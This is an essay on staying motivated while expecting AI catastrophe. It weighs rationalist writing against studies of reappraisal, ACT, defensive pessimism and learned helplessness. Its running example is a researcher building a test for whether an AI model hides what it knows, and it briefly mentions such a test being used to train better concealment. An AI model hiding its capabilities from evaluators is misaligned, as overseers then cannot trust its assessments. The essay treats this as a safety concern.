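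The difference is easy to lose in practice, because a person who keeps dwelling on cheerful truths may end up with a lopsided picture. Someone who stays calm by remembering that people have solved hard problems before may only be choosing what to think about, or may have started to expect success without noticing. One way to tell is to ask what odds they would accept in a bet. Ruby suspects that many people who say their plan has a 3% chance feel in their gut that it is far more likely to work. He thinks dignity points may reduce the temptation to inflate the odds, because people can make plans that will probably earn a point.

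Ruby's companion post of April 2025, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, applies his rules to other people's methods and faults one, by a writer named Sarah, for looking away. Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* describes an approach that he believes involves no self-deception and doesn't cauterise parts of himself. Judging by their conversations, he thinks it is close to Soares's. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a 2023 compilation of advice, sets an even higher ideal, a wellbeing that would last if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero.

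People who pursue that ideal carelessly risk becoming numb. One forum writer recommended giving up hope and silencing the emotional parts of the mind while still reasoning about how to contribute the most, but admitted to explaining poorly how to do this. A commenter on *Feeling Rational* doubted that people can reason without any feeling, citing studies of patients with brain lesions. Soares avoids this problem because he wants more kinds of feeling, including resolve, at the right moments.

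### Experiments on changing and hiding feelings

Psychologists distinguish reappraisal, thinking about a situation differently to change how you feel about it, from suppression, holding back a feeling or the signs of it. Soares's red room is an exercise in reappraisal. Smiling through a picnic while dreading Monday is suppression.

In *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (1998), James Gross compared reappraisal with suppression by showing 120 people a disgusting film. He asked some to think about the film in a way that would make them feel nothing, and others to hide any feelings from an observer. The rest just watched. Both instructions reduced visible signs of disgust. The people who reappraised also felt less disgust, while those who suppressed showed more activity in the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for stress.

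*Dealing With Feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. Reappraising the situation reduced emotion by 0.36 standard deviations on average. Taking another perspective reduced it by 0.45, which makes the average person who did so less emotional than about 67% of the comparison group. Trying to suppress the feeling itself had almost no effect (−0.04), and trying to suppress thoughts about its cause was, if anything, slightly counterproductive (−0.12). Hiding the outward signs of emotion had an effect of 0.32, but the pooled measures included outward behaviour, which hiding directly changes.

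These results favour Soares's exercise over hiding one's feelings. But a disgusting film lasts a few minutes and requires nothing of the viewer, while AI risk goes on for years and calls for action. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, measured how well 170 people could reappraise and how much control they had over recent stressful events. Better reappraisers were less depressed when their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed when they could have changed their situation. The study was correlational, so it can't show that reappraisal caused either result, but it fits the idea that bad feelings are worth paying attention to when a person can do something about their cause. Each person working on AI risk has almost no control over the outcome but a good deal of control over their own contribution.

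Research on politics is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Soares's view that resolve can survive without the grim mood. For *The Political Is Personal*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2023) had 198 Americans keep daily diaries for two weeks and another 811 for three. Political events upset people, and upset people were more motivated to protest or volunteer. Those who reappraised or distracted themselves felt better but were less motivated to act, and later experiments supported this trade-off. These studies didn't test people who had practised keeping their resolve while letting go of the grim mood, and a salaried researcher with a deadline depends less on anger than a volunteer does. Even so, anyone who takes Soares's advice should check after a few months that they are still doing the work.

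### When the gauge won't detach

Soares writes as though people can break the connection between their mood and the state of the world just by noticing it. A LessWrong reader who had noticed it but was still having trouble asked for advice. One answer described attention as a mixture of willpower, habit and outside influence, and gave much the same advice as for procrastination. It suggested putting a to-do list on the wall by the desk and starting on a chosen project as soon as there was free time, without first setting aside time to be sad. It also said that meditation might help people believe their attention is partly under their control.

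The same answer suggested looking for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it. It argued that people sometimes feel bad to show that they care, and that the habit is easier to drop once they see it as a bid for status. That may be true of some people, but it is unkind to assume this about someone who is frightened. Elsewhere on the site, a young man who had been through depression and a breakup made a gentler suggestion. He said the first step was to stop believing that the situation makes psychological pain necessary. He also said his own pain eased only after hard work on his mental health, including several kinds of meditation.

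Others told the original reader to start working on the state of the world, do as much as possible and take some consolation in that. This advice suits people who are upset because they are doing nothing, but it won't help much with constant, extreme distress in someone who already works on AI risk all week.

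## Acceptance in therapy and in the essays

Advice to let go of useless dread only helps people who can follow it. Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT, pronounced as one word) assumes that the dread may stay. ACT therapists teach people to stop fighting painful thoughts and feelings and to do what matters to them while still in pain. Steven Hayes, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, developed the therapy with colleagues and had tested an early version by 1986.

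Hayes, Masuda and De Mey describe two earlier generations of behaviour therapy in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy and the Third Wave of Behavior Therapy*. The first relied on conditioning, and the second on changing what patients think. A cognitive therapist might help a patient test the thought "I am worthless" against the evidence. An ACT therapist tries to weaken the thought's control over what the patient does, without trying to change its content. This is an advantage for somebody who fears AI doom, because the fear may be correct and few therapists could show that it is mistaken.

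### Giving up the fight with feelings

The founders of ACT trace much human suffering to language. In one of their examples, a cat scratches a child, who later cries and runs away on hearing the words "oh, look! A cat". An animal can avoid pain by staying away from the place where it happened, but words can bring pain back to a person anywhere. Words can also make people distressed about things that have never happened, such as human extinction.

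People who can't get away from painful thoughts often start fighting them. Hayes and his co-workers call this experiential avoidance, meaning attempts to change or escape inner experiences even when doing so causes harm. It tends to backfire, because a person who tries not to think of red cars has to keep red cars in mind. ACT therapists sometimes ask clients to imagine that a perfect lie detector is monitoring them and that somebody will shoot them at the first sign of anxiety, a threat under which hardly anyone could stay calm. Hayes, Strosahl and Wilson (2012), in *Psychological Flexibility as a Unified Model of Human Functioning*, allow for exceptions, such as a nurse who sets her feelings aside in an emergency room. They think avoidance is most harmful when people use it everywhere.

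ACT often begins with a step that its founders named "creative hopelessness", a name that may put off people who already think the world is ending. The therapist asks what the client has done to get rid of an unwanted feeling, and whether any of it has worked. The client may imagine having fallen into a hole with only a shovel, digging harder and harder, and coming to therapy for a bigger shovel. The therapist wants the client to stop digging, which here means to stop trying to get rid of the feeling.

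The hopelessness applies to this struggle, not to the client. In *Guidelines for Working with Creative Hopelessness*, Hayes, Walser and Luoma tell therapists to make that clear. They also warn therapists against trying to win an argument about whether the struggle has failed, because clients have to notice this from their own experience. Most clients start to feel more hopeful at this stage.

### Values and goals

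In ACT, a value is a way of living that a person chooses and can act on at any time but never finish, while a goal can be achieved. Being a loving father is a value, and taking the children swimming on Saturday is a goal. If the father becomes bedridden, he can't take them swimming, but he can still act on the value by telling them stories.

A person can also act on a value without seeing the result they want. Hayes and colleagues give the example of someone who works for equality between men and women but may never see it. They also describe Viktor Frankl, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp, who kept his wife constantly in mind without knowing whether she was alive. They count this as acting on a value, although it took place entirely in his head.

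The therapy's general aim is psychological flexibility, the ability to pay attention to the present and to keep going or change course depending on which serves one's values. The founders divide this ability into six processes: acceptance, defusion, contact with the present moment, self-as-context, values and committed action.

### A researcher who can't start work

Suppose a researcher who puts the risk of doom at 90% has to write a test on Monday morning that might show whether an AI model hides what it knows. She thinks "there's no point, we're all going to die", feels her stomach tighten and opens the news to see whether anything has changed, and by eleven she has written nothing.

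A therapist might first ask what she does when this happens. She rereads the arguments for doom in the hope of finding a mistake, looks for encouraging announcements, or waits until she feels like working. Each brings a few minutes of relief but takes an hour. Once she sees the pattern, she can try the six processes instead.

**Acceptance.** She lets her stomach be tight and takes an interest in how the feeling rises and falls, instead of opening the news to get rid of it. If she does this only to make the feeling go away, she is still trying to control it, a mistake that Hayes and colleagues say clients often make at first.

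In defusion, a person practises seeing a thought as just a thought. They might say "I am having the thought that there's no point", or repeat the word "doom" aloud for thirty seconds until it is only a noise. The thought may keep coming back, but they don't have to act on it.

**Contact with the present moment.** Her attention has wandered to a future in which everyone is dead. She notices the chair, the screen and the empty file, and brings her attention back whenever it wanders again.

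**Self-as-context** is the sense of being the person who notices thoughts and feelings, rather than being those thoughts and feelings. ACT therapists compare it to a chessboard. People usually side with the white pieces, their pleasant thoughts, and try to knock the black ones off, but the board holds both, whoever wins. The researcher noticed excitement last week and notices despair today. She may also have become known among her friends as the one who says the world is ending, and feel obliged to live up to it. ACT's founders regard attachment to a description of oneself as a common cause of rigid behaviour.

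**Values.** The therapist asks what she wants her life to stand for, and she says protecting people and doing honest work. If she had chosen this answer to avoid feeling guilty, it wouldn't count as a value in ACT. This is close to Soares's objection to guilt as a motive.

**Committed action.** She decides to write one test case before lunch, and then another. When she drifts back to the news at two o'clock, she takes responsibility for it and starts again. Commitment also includes changing course, so she should stop working on the test if it turns out to be useless.

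By evening she may feel no better, and she still thinks doom is 90% likely. By ACT's standards the day went well, because she spent more of it on something she cares about.

### Where ACT and the essays agree

ACT and the essays both separate action from mood. Soares wants people to turn down the grim-o-meter when grimness doesn't help them, while an ACT therapist would leave the mood alone and ask what the person wants to do next. ACT is therefore a better fit for people who have tried and failed to change their mood. Soares also hopes that people can panic once and be done with it. An ACT therapist would expect the fear to come back and would not treat its return as a failure.

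Yudkowsky is closer to ACT here, because he asks people to decide how they will behave and doesn't claim that they can decide not to suffer.

ACT and the essays also separate action from the predicted outcome. Under Yudkowsky's idea of dignity, people can make progress while expecting to die, and in ACT they can act well on a value toward an end they may never see. An ACT therapist may ask clients to write what they would like on their tombstone, and the 2022 post remarks on what would look better on humanity's tombstone. *Another Way to Be Okay*, a LessWrong essay, advises people facing doom to keep striving, choose achievable goals that stretch them a little, and improve their own corner of the world, which is close to ACT's committed action.

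These parallels come from comparing the two bodies of writing and don't show that the essayists borrowed from ACT. Similar ideas are much older than either, and the Stoics had their own version.

### Where they differ

Dignity points still measure results. Suppose the researcher publishes her test and a careless company uses it to train a model that hides its knowledge better. If this lowers humanity's odds of survival, her project loses dignity points, however good her intentions were. In ACT, the bad result doesn't undo the value she acted on, and she can act on that value again by warning people about the problem.

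This makes a value steadier than a dignity score but much less useful for choosing between projects. The researcher can't work out from "protecting people" whether to write tests or lobby for a law. She could even go on doing comfortable, useless work because it feels like protecting people. ACT offers some defence against this, since a flexible person pays attention to the consequences of what they do. But while a father soon finds out whether his children enjoy his stories, a researcher may never find out whether her test made a catastrophe less likely, so she still needs an estimate of how much each project helps. She could use that estimate to choose a project and rely on her values for the motivation to work on it.

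The founders of ACT would resist basing the whole commitment on such estimates. They distinguish a decision, which depends on reasons and can weaken when the reasons change, from a choice, which a person makes knowing the reasons for and against but not because of them. They count values as choices. This would be bad advice about projects, because somebody who learns that a project does harm ought to drop it. It makes more sense for caring what happens to other people, which shouldn't depend on the latest p(doom) estimate.

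The deepest difference concerns truth. Yudkowsky insists that the only purpose of beliefs is to be true. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, Hayes, Luoma and colleagues (2006) instead judge by "workability", meaning whether something helps people live by their values. One of their examples of a troublesome thought is "life is hopeless", which causes trouble when someone responds to it as they would to a life that really was hopeless. They advise therapists neither to accept a client's belief that a situation is hopeless nor to argue against it.

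Because of this, a therapist can help the researcher without having any opinion about AI. But if her 90% estimate is badly wrong, the therapist won't tell her. She might refuse to save for old age, or decide not to have children, because of an estimate she has never examined. The essays are more useful here because they tell her to find out what is true.

Defusion could also interfere with her estimate. In an experiment with eight people, repeating a word until it lost its meaning made negative thoughts about themselves less distressing and less believable. That is welcome when the thought is "I am stupid". But if the researcher's estimate of doom falls from 90% to 60% because she has repeated the word "doom" for thirty seconds, she has made herself feel better by becoming less accurate, unless 90% was too high. The exercise should not change the odds at which she would bet, even if the thought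 interferes less with her work afterward.

### Calm work on a hopeless task

One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further than either ACT or the 2022 post. Its writer claims that people can be at peace and work hard against doom even while believing that nothing they do will make a difference. One day, while clearly aware of the reasons for expecting doom, the writer noticed that they felt no distress and no urge to avoid a futile plan. They attributed this to no longer wanting the gloom to go away and no longer grasping at hope. They thought it might be a fluke, and linked it to meditation lessons in which a teacher tells listeners to give up the struggle.

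The writer argues that if people can work peacefully when the situation is hopeless, they should be able to do so when it is less dire. This doesn't follow, because uncertainty can be harder to bear than certainty, as Ruby noticed when he felt the pull of maximum pessimism. Somebody sure of doom is no longer waiting to find out, while somebody who puts it at 50% may be anxious about every piece of news.

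To show the value of persistence, the writer describes a match in *Zero-K*, an online strategy game, in which they were losing badly and could build nothing but boxes of dirt. They kept playing without expecting to recover, the opponent grew careless or bored, and the writer slowly won by throwing dirt. The story illustrates the danger of giving up too early well. The effort wasn't futile, because the writer was wrong about the odds. That is a reason to doubt one's own certainty of defeat, but not a reason to work on something that really can't help. People also tend to remember the seemingly hopeless games they won more than the ones they lost.

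A commenter objected strongly that dignity in Yudkowsky's sense is a reward for improving the odds of survival, and that nobody earns it merely for trying. The commenter argued that people who know a plan has no chance of helping should look for a different one. If they think it has some chance but find the struggle exhausting, the commenter saw nothing wrong with putting the plan's impact out of mind while they work.

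The writer largely agreed. They still thought people should choose whatever was most likely to help, and had used complete futility as an extreme case to show how far peace of mind could go. They also suggested imagining a world that survives and asking how one had contributed to it. This can produce useful ideas, but it can also encourage convenient assumptions.

The commenter was right about effort that is certain to change nothing, but set the threshold very low, objecting to work without "even a 1/10^20 chance". Taken literally, that chance of saving 8.3 billion people amounts to less than a billionth of a life saved in expectation, not counting future generations. Ordinary help to other people would be a better use of the time.

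Acceptance and commitment therapy doesn't support calmly continuing a futile task. Its founders want people to notice when something isn't working, and they list "avoidant persistence" among the forms of psychological inflexibility. A researcher may keep polishing a useless project because she would have to face her fear if she stopped. If she values protecting people and knows the project protects nobody, she would do better to spend the time on a project that might, or with people she loves.

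The forum writer expected that some readers could reach the same state simply by following the instruction "Just give up the struggle." The founders of ACT would doubt it. They say that people rarely learn acceptance from instructions, because people follow instructions to solve a problem, usually feeling bad. The founders teach acceptance with metaphors and exercises instead.

### How well ACT works

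Several small laboratory experiments tested whether people can act differently while still feeling pain. In one that Hayes and colleagues describe, 32 college students put a hand in very cold water. Some first had 90 minutes of training in acceptance and defusion, while others learned a standard method of managing pain or discussed pain. The students with ACT training reported pain as intense as everyone else's but kept their hands in the water significantly longer. Another experiment gave people the reasoning behind acceptance, with or without exercises to practise it. Only those who did the exercises became better at tolerating pain, which suggests that reading an essay may not be enough to learn acceptance. The second study had only 28 participants, and the pain of cold water is mild and brief compared with years of fear.

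A workplace trial offers some evidence against the worry that acceptance makes people passive. Frank Bond and David Bunce randomly assigned 90 workers to nine hours of ACT, nine hours of training in removing sources of stress at work, or a waiting list. Three months later, the ACT group had better general mental health than the other two. They had also become better at finding ways to reduce stress at work, as had the group trained to do so. This is more encouraging than the diary studies of politics, in which people who made themselves feel better were less motivated to act. But workers can often do something about their own workplace, and may get quick results.

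In a larger review in 2012, ACT's founders estimated its average advantage over comparison groups at about 0.65 standard deviations, which would mean the typical person who had ACT did better than about 74% of people in those groups. The founders had an interest in the result, and in 2006 they had said there were too few good studies to conclude that ACT generally works better than other active treatments.

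*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) discusses considerable evidence that trials make therapy look better than it is when they compare it with a waiting list. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for patients with chronic pain* reviews trials that mostly used waiting lists or usual care, and reports that ACT reduced pain's interference with daily life by 0.50 and functional impairment by 0.74.

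Cancer patients are a closer comparison, because their fears are often realistic. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer*, pooled 16 randomised trials with 711 patients. ACT reduced anxiety by 0.41 standard deviations and depression by 0.45, and both benefits lasted to later follow-ups. It didn't significantly relieve physical symptoms. The reduction in anxiety was significant compared with usual care, but not compared with a waiting list or another activity such as group meetings. The trials in each comparison were few and small, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. The reviewers rated six trials at low risk of bias, nine as raising some concerns and one at high risk.

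Most of these trials provide little evidence about dying, since many of the patients were being treated for cancers that people often survive, or had finished treatment. One trial, however, recruited people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer that surgeons couldn't remove. Twenty patients had six fifty-minute sessions of ACT by telephone, and another twenty had education and support. Six of the ACT patients had dropped out by the end of treatment, compared with two of the others. With so few patients, the trial can't settle whether ACT helps people who have little time left.

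Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,352 participants in *Effect of acceptance and commitment therapy for adolescent depression* and found that depression fell more where psychological flexibility improved more. That fits the founders' theory that the therapy works by increasing flexibility, but it doesn't prove it, because people who are becoming less depressed may find it easier to be flexible.

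All of this concerns people with cancer, chronic pain, depression or stress at work. Applying it to fear of AI doom is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since ACT doesn't depend on what a person fears. A bigger problem for LessWrong readers may be that they are trying to learn acceptance alone. *The Efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Transitional-Age Youth*, a review of trials with young people, reports average benefits of 0.69 to 0.73 on its main outcomes. The benefits were larger with a guide, and the studies of unguided ACT showed no significant effect. Somebody who has read a few essays and still can't start work in the morning has good reason to look for a therapist.

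## Whether expecting failure sustains effort

A person who has learned to work alongside their dread may still expect the work to fail, and psychologists have studied how that expectation affects effort. Some experiments suggest that anxious people do better when they expect the worst. In others, animals and people gave up when nothing they did made a difference. How either result applies to AI doom depends on whether the person expects their own project or humanity to fail.

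### Defensive pessimism

In the 1980s the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor gave the name "defensive pessimism" to a strategy they saw in anxious people who usually did well. A defensive pessimist sets low expectations for a task, imagines in detail what could go wrong, and prepares for it. In *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, Norem (2008) gives the example of Sarah, an anxious traveller who pictures heavy traffic, an overweight suitcase and the airline losing her presentation. So she leaves early, weighs the suitcase and carries a second copy of the presentation.

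Defensive and depressive pessimists both expect the worst, but depressive pessimists also think their past went badly. Norem and Cantor (1986), in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, screened out depressive pessimists by accepting only students with good grades who agreed that they had generally done well. According to *Psychometric characteristics and factorial structures of the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire—Spanish Version*, typical pessimists are passive, while defensive pessimists reflect and plan. A resigned person expects a bad result and has stopped trying to change it.

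Norem also distinguishes defensive pessimism from rumination, in which people keep going over past troubles, and from self-handicapping, in which they create obstacles for themselves so that failure will not reflect on their ability. A person who expects AI doom could be doing any of these. A researcher who lists the ways her safety test might mislead, and then fixes them, is a defensive pessimist. If she runs the test carelessly because "we're doomed anyway", she may be self-handicapping, since extinction would give her an excuse for bad work.

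### Anagrams and darts

Norem and Cantor screened 1,027 psychology students and chose 35 optimists and 34 defensive pessimists for the experiment in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*. The students predicted how well they would do at solving anagrams, took a timed test and received false scores, 10 percentage points above or below an invented average. The pessimists expected to do worse than the optimists but did just as well. Optimists claimed more control over their performance when they thought they had succeeded than when they thought they had failed. The pessimists did not show this pattern, perhaps because they had prepared themselves for failure and so had less need to explain it away.

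In another 1986 paper, *Defensive pessimism*, Norem and Cantor told some students that they should expect to do well. Defensive pessimists who heard this did worse than those who didn't, but the encouragement did not harm the optimists. Norem and Cantor concluded that low expectations had been keeping the pessimists' anxiety under control. Without them, the pessimists were still anxious and no longer felt ready for a bad result.

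In 1996 Stacie Spencer and Norem tested the same idea with darts. They randomly assigned defensive pessimists and optimists to imagine a flawless performance, imagine things going wrong, or relax by picturing something irrelevant, such as lying on a beach. The defensive pessimists threw best after imagining things going wrong. Optimists did better after relaxing than after imagining mistakes, so the study doesn't support recommending pessimism to everyone.

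Later tests have been less clear. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, Parra (2009) gave people three sets of 15 anagrams with or without encouragement and did not reproduce the 1986 result. In *Defensive Pessimism and Goal Setting*, Guth (2018) analysed data from 256 people who had to think of new uses for an everyday object. She gave some a difficult target of 12 uses and told others to do their best. She expected the target to hurt defensive pessimists, but it helped people at every point between optimism and defensive pessimism, except those nearer the pessimistic end who also received encouragement. This suggests that pessimists can benefit from a demanding goal if nobody insists they will reach it.

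*The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists* (Seery, West and colleagues, 2008) examined whether thinking about disaster uses up anxiety before a task begins, or raises anxiety and makes people more careful. The researchers had 27 defensive pessimists and 31 other students write about success, failure or something relaxing. The students then took a three-minute test in which they had to find the word linking three others, such as "ball" for "base, snow, dance", while instruments recorded their heart activity and blood flow.

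Defensive pessimists who had written about failure showed a stronger threat response than those who had written about relaxing. They also guessed less, with about 17% giving at least one wrong answer, compared with 80% after the relaxing exercise. But they did not get significantly more answers right. The groups averaged only about nine defensive pessimists each, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement or exaggerated the change in guessing. The study supports the idea that anxiety makes these people careful, which would help somebody checking a safety test for errors but might hurt somebody who needs to try many strange ideas quickly.

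### The pessimism and the planning

Defensive pessimism combines low expectations with careful preparation, and most of its benefit may come from the preparation. In two studies, *If you plan, then you can* (2009) separated the habit of reflecting on what might happen from the pessimism itself. The reflection made defensive pessimists' goals more important to them, increased their effort and even raised their initial expectations. The pessimism increased anxiety, lowered expectations and hindered performance. If the preparation is what helps, people who prepare just as carefully without expecting failure would do no worse.

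Norem reports that attempts to make defensive pessimists more optimistic, or just to improve their mood, led to poorer performance, apparently because they use feeling bad as a cue to work harder. A survey of students, *The role of neuroticism and conscientious facets in academic motivation*, found that anxiety predicted more motivation once the analysis controlled for related traits, while depression and vulnerability to stress predicted less. *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation* found no difference in motivation between highly optimistic students and those high in both anxiety and defensive pessimism. But the pessimist group included only students who were also very satisfied with their course, so it probably left out those who had real reasons to expect failure.

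Evidence on the long-term effects conflicts. According to *Associations between Profiles of Self-Esteem and Achievement Goals*, defensive pessimism helps students academically in the short term but harms their emotional health later. An early study that Norem worked on seemed to support this, because by their third year of college defensive pessimists had slightly lower grades and more stress than optimists. But the study had not controlled for their initial stress. A later study compared defensive pessimists with equally anxious students who did not use the strategy. Through college and the year after, the defensive pessimists' self-esteem rose almost to the optimists' level, while that of the other anxious students fell. Defensive pessimism may have disadvantages compared with being calm, but it may still be a good choice for anxious people.

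One study found that during the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Singapore, defensive pessimists worried more than optimists did but also took more of the precautions that health authorities recommended. The outbreak is closer to AI risk than darts are, because it was deadly and beyond any one person's control. But each person could reduce their own risk of SARS by following the advice, whereas nobody can take a precaution that protects only themselves from a hostile superintelligence.

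### Learned helplessness

In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received matching shocks that they could not stop, and eight received none. The next day, the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. One of the unshocked dogs did that badly, and none of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did.

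The dogs in the first two groups had received similar shocks, so Seligman and Maier attributed the difference to control. They defined an event as uncontrollable if it is equally likely whether or not the animal responds. They thought the passive dogs had learned that the shocks were uncontrollable and expected the same in the box. In a second experiment, dogs that had already learned to escape were much less likely to become helpless after shocks they couldn't stop.

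The theory didn't explain why some people give up after a failure and others don't. In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale proposed that the difference depends on how people explain the failure. They may blame themselves or their circumstances, and may see the cause as lasting or temporary, and as affecting everything they do or only one part of life. On this view, a student who thinks "I can't do anything right" will become passive in more situations, and for longer, than one who thinks "that exam was badly written".

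Their paper also distinguished personal helplessness, where other people could solve the problem, from universal helplessness, where nobody could. Its example of universal helplessness was a father who tries everything to save a child dying of leukaemia. He may give up trying, but he has no reason to think less of himself. The strongest pessimists' view of AI doom is close to this case. On the 1978 theory, someone who believes nobody can prevent doom might keep their self-respect but still stop working.

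In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation. Decades of brain research, mostly in rats, had persuaded them that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged bad events. Such events activate brainstem cells that release serotonin and make an animal passive and anxious. If the animal can control what is happening, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. So the dogs that could press the panel had learned that they had control, while the others had simply reacted to the shocks. Experiencing control also changed the circuit in rats, which protected them from later stress they couldn't control.

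The reversal affects how one might help a discouraged researcher. If people become passive because they conclude that effort is useless, an argument about the odds, like those in several of the essays, might change their minds. If prolonged distress makes people passive unless something signals control, the researcher may need a task in which she can see her actions have an effect more than she needs a better argument. The experiments used electric shocks, however, and years of dread about AI may not affect the brain in the same way.

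### Picturing the goal and then the obstacle

In many experiments on persistence, people who expected to succeed tried for longer. In 1979 Charles Carver, Paul Blaney and Michael Scheier led people to expect to do well or badly, then gave them an insoluble puzzle. Making people more aware of themselves increased persistence among those who expected to do well and reduced it among those who expected to do badly.

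Persistence is not always useful. Lisa Aspinwall and Linda Richter found in 1999 that optimists gave up on unsolvable tasks sooner than other people when they had something else to try. In other experiments, optimism made people persist longer, but it improved their results by less than people expected.

Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues have studied mental contrasting, a technique in which a person pictures a goal they want and then the obstacle in the way. In four experiments published in 2001, some people did this, while others only pictured the happy future or only thought about the present difficulties. Contrasting made people strongly committed to goals they thought they could achieve and weakly committed to goals they thought they couldn't. The others were moderately committed whatever they thought of their chances.

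Contrasting therefore seems to make people act on their expectations, which helps them drop hopeless goals. But someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 10% would probably become less committed to bringing about a flourishing future if she pictured it and then thought hard about what stands in the way. Ladish says that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning, but the experiments suggest that many people who also look closely at the odds would find it harder to get up. The experiments measure how committed people feel, though, and a goal with a 10% chance can still be worth more effort than one with a 90% chance if far more depends on it.

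### From three minutes to thirty years

The defensive pessimists in these experiments had good reason to expect to do well. Seery and colleagues, like Norem and Cantor, accepted only students who reported past academic success, to exclude "realistic" pessimists, whose past results justified their low expectations. People who expect AI doom think of themselves as realistic pessimists. Humanity has no record of aligning superintelligent systems that would make their pessimism look exaggerated, so the experiments provide little evidence about them. The findings apply much better to an accomplished researcher who is always sure her next paper will fail.

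This is a problem for anyone who follows Yudkowsky's rule that beliefs are only for being true. By Norem and Cantor's definition, defensive pessimists discount their past successes and expect worse than the evidence supports. Like the comfortable improbability, this expectation is adopted because it helps, but it is too pessimistic rather than too hopeful. A person can obey the rule and keep most of the benefit by rehearsing what might go wrong without inflating its probability. For example, Sarah can pack a spare copy without believing that the airline will lose her suitcase.

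Laboratory tasks also end. One statement that Norem and Cantor used to identify defensive pessimists was "When I do well in academic situations, I often feel relieved". A student feels that relief several times a term, but an alignment researcher may never feel it about extinction, because the world's survival so far doesn't show that the danger has passed. Seery and colleagues warned that frequent threat responses could damage health over time, and without results to interrupt them, those responses could last a whole career.

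People tend to work less hard in a group, especially if nobody can tell who did what. This is called social loafing. But Kipling Williams and Steven Karau found in 1991 that people worked harder in a group than alone if they cared about the task and expected their partners to do it badly. Someone who expects little of humanity might work harder for the same reason, thinking that nobody else will do the job. One person could make up for weak partners in such experiments, but nobody can make up for the rest of the world, and a researcher who tried would probably exhaust herself.

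### A researcher who expects doom and is making progress

Suppose the researcher from the last section, who puts the risk of doom at 90%, is making good progress on her test for whether an AI model hides what it knows. The theories agree on a good deal about her, provided we separate what she expects about doom from what she expects about her test.

Work on defensive pessimism predicts that an anxious researcher will do well by imagining how a test could fail, since each failure she imagines gives her something to fix. Imagining extinction doesn't give her anything she can fix right away. A colleague who assures her that the test will work may make her less careful, although the evidence for this is mixed. The research doesn't predict that raising her p(doom) to 95% would make her work harder.

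In the 1978 version of learned helplessness, her response depends on how far her pessimism spreads. If she thinks "one test can't save the world", her explanation is limited to the world's fate, and she can carry on with the test. If she thinks "nothing anyone does matters", the theory predicts that she will become passive about the test too, even though her work affects it. The 2016 version is more encouraging, because each bug she fixes is an experience of control, which might protect her from some of the effects of the distress she can't control. But it also predicts that she will struggle if the project stalls for a year, even if her p(doom) falls in the meantime.

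Mental contrasting predicts that she will commit herself more strongly if she pictures a finished test and then the bug in front of her. She may lose heart if she pictures a safe world and then the race between AI companies. All this favours Yudkowsky's general idea of giving people a goal they can reach, but it doesn't show that the goal has to be dignity.

### Whether dignity points restore the sense of control

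Suppose she has an 80% chance of finishing the test if she works on it and no chance if she doesn't. By Seligman and Maier's 1967 definition, she has a great deal of control over whether she finishes. Suppose also that her work raises humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 10.001%. That saves 83,000 lives in expectation, but extinction is almost equally likely whether or not she works, so by the same definition she is almost helpless to prevent it.

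Dignity points resemble control in one important way, because people earn them only if their actions make a difference. But her difference is still small when measured in bits. Raising humanity's chances from 10% to 10.001% adds about 0.00016 bits, so she would need more than 6,000 such projects to earn one bit. The 2022 post's example of doubling humanity's chances fits the whole field's efforts better than one person's.

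She also can't observe herself earning the points. A dog that pressed the panel felt the shock stop, and a programmer sees the test run. No instrument measures humanity's log odds, so she has to estimate her own score, and nothing will correct her if she overestimates it. Here, progress on her test motivates her. The points are useful mainly if she has begun to think that finishing the test is meaningless because everyone will die. They then give her a reason to see it as progress towards something she cares about. Somebody who already sees it that way gains little from keeping score.

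Believing that one has control can help even when one doesn't use it. Around 1970 David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to loud bursts of noise and gave some of them a button that would stop it, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Those who had the button but didn't press it later persisted longer at unsolvable puzzles than people without one. An exaggerated idea of one's dignity might have a similar effect, but it would be a false belief kept because it was useful, and dignity points were invented to avoid such beliefs.

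### Evidence from AI safety workers

Some readers say the essays discouraged them, and others say the essays spurred them on. This is compatible with the experiments, in which the same gloomy exercise helped some people and hindered others. The readers' accounts can't show how common each reaction is among people who work on AI safety.

A survey that only compared burnout with p(doom) could mislead. Exhausted people may give higher estimates because they are exhausted, as Ruby noticed about depression. The survey would also miss people who had already left the field in despair, which would make high estimates look less harmful than they are. A better study would ask people for their p(doom) and, separately, how much progress they had made on their own project in the past month, then follow them for a year or two, including those who left. If the theories of control are right, a stalled project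 should predict burnout better than a high p(doom), and people with a high p(doom) should suffer most when their own work stalls.

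## Philosophies of trying without expecting success

The experiments suggest that people keep going when they can see their effort having an effect. They don't show whether a person can sincerely pursue a goal she expects not to reach, or whether the effort is worth anything if she fails. Philosophers have argued about both questions since antiquity.

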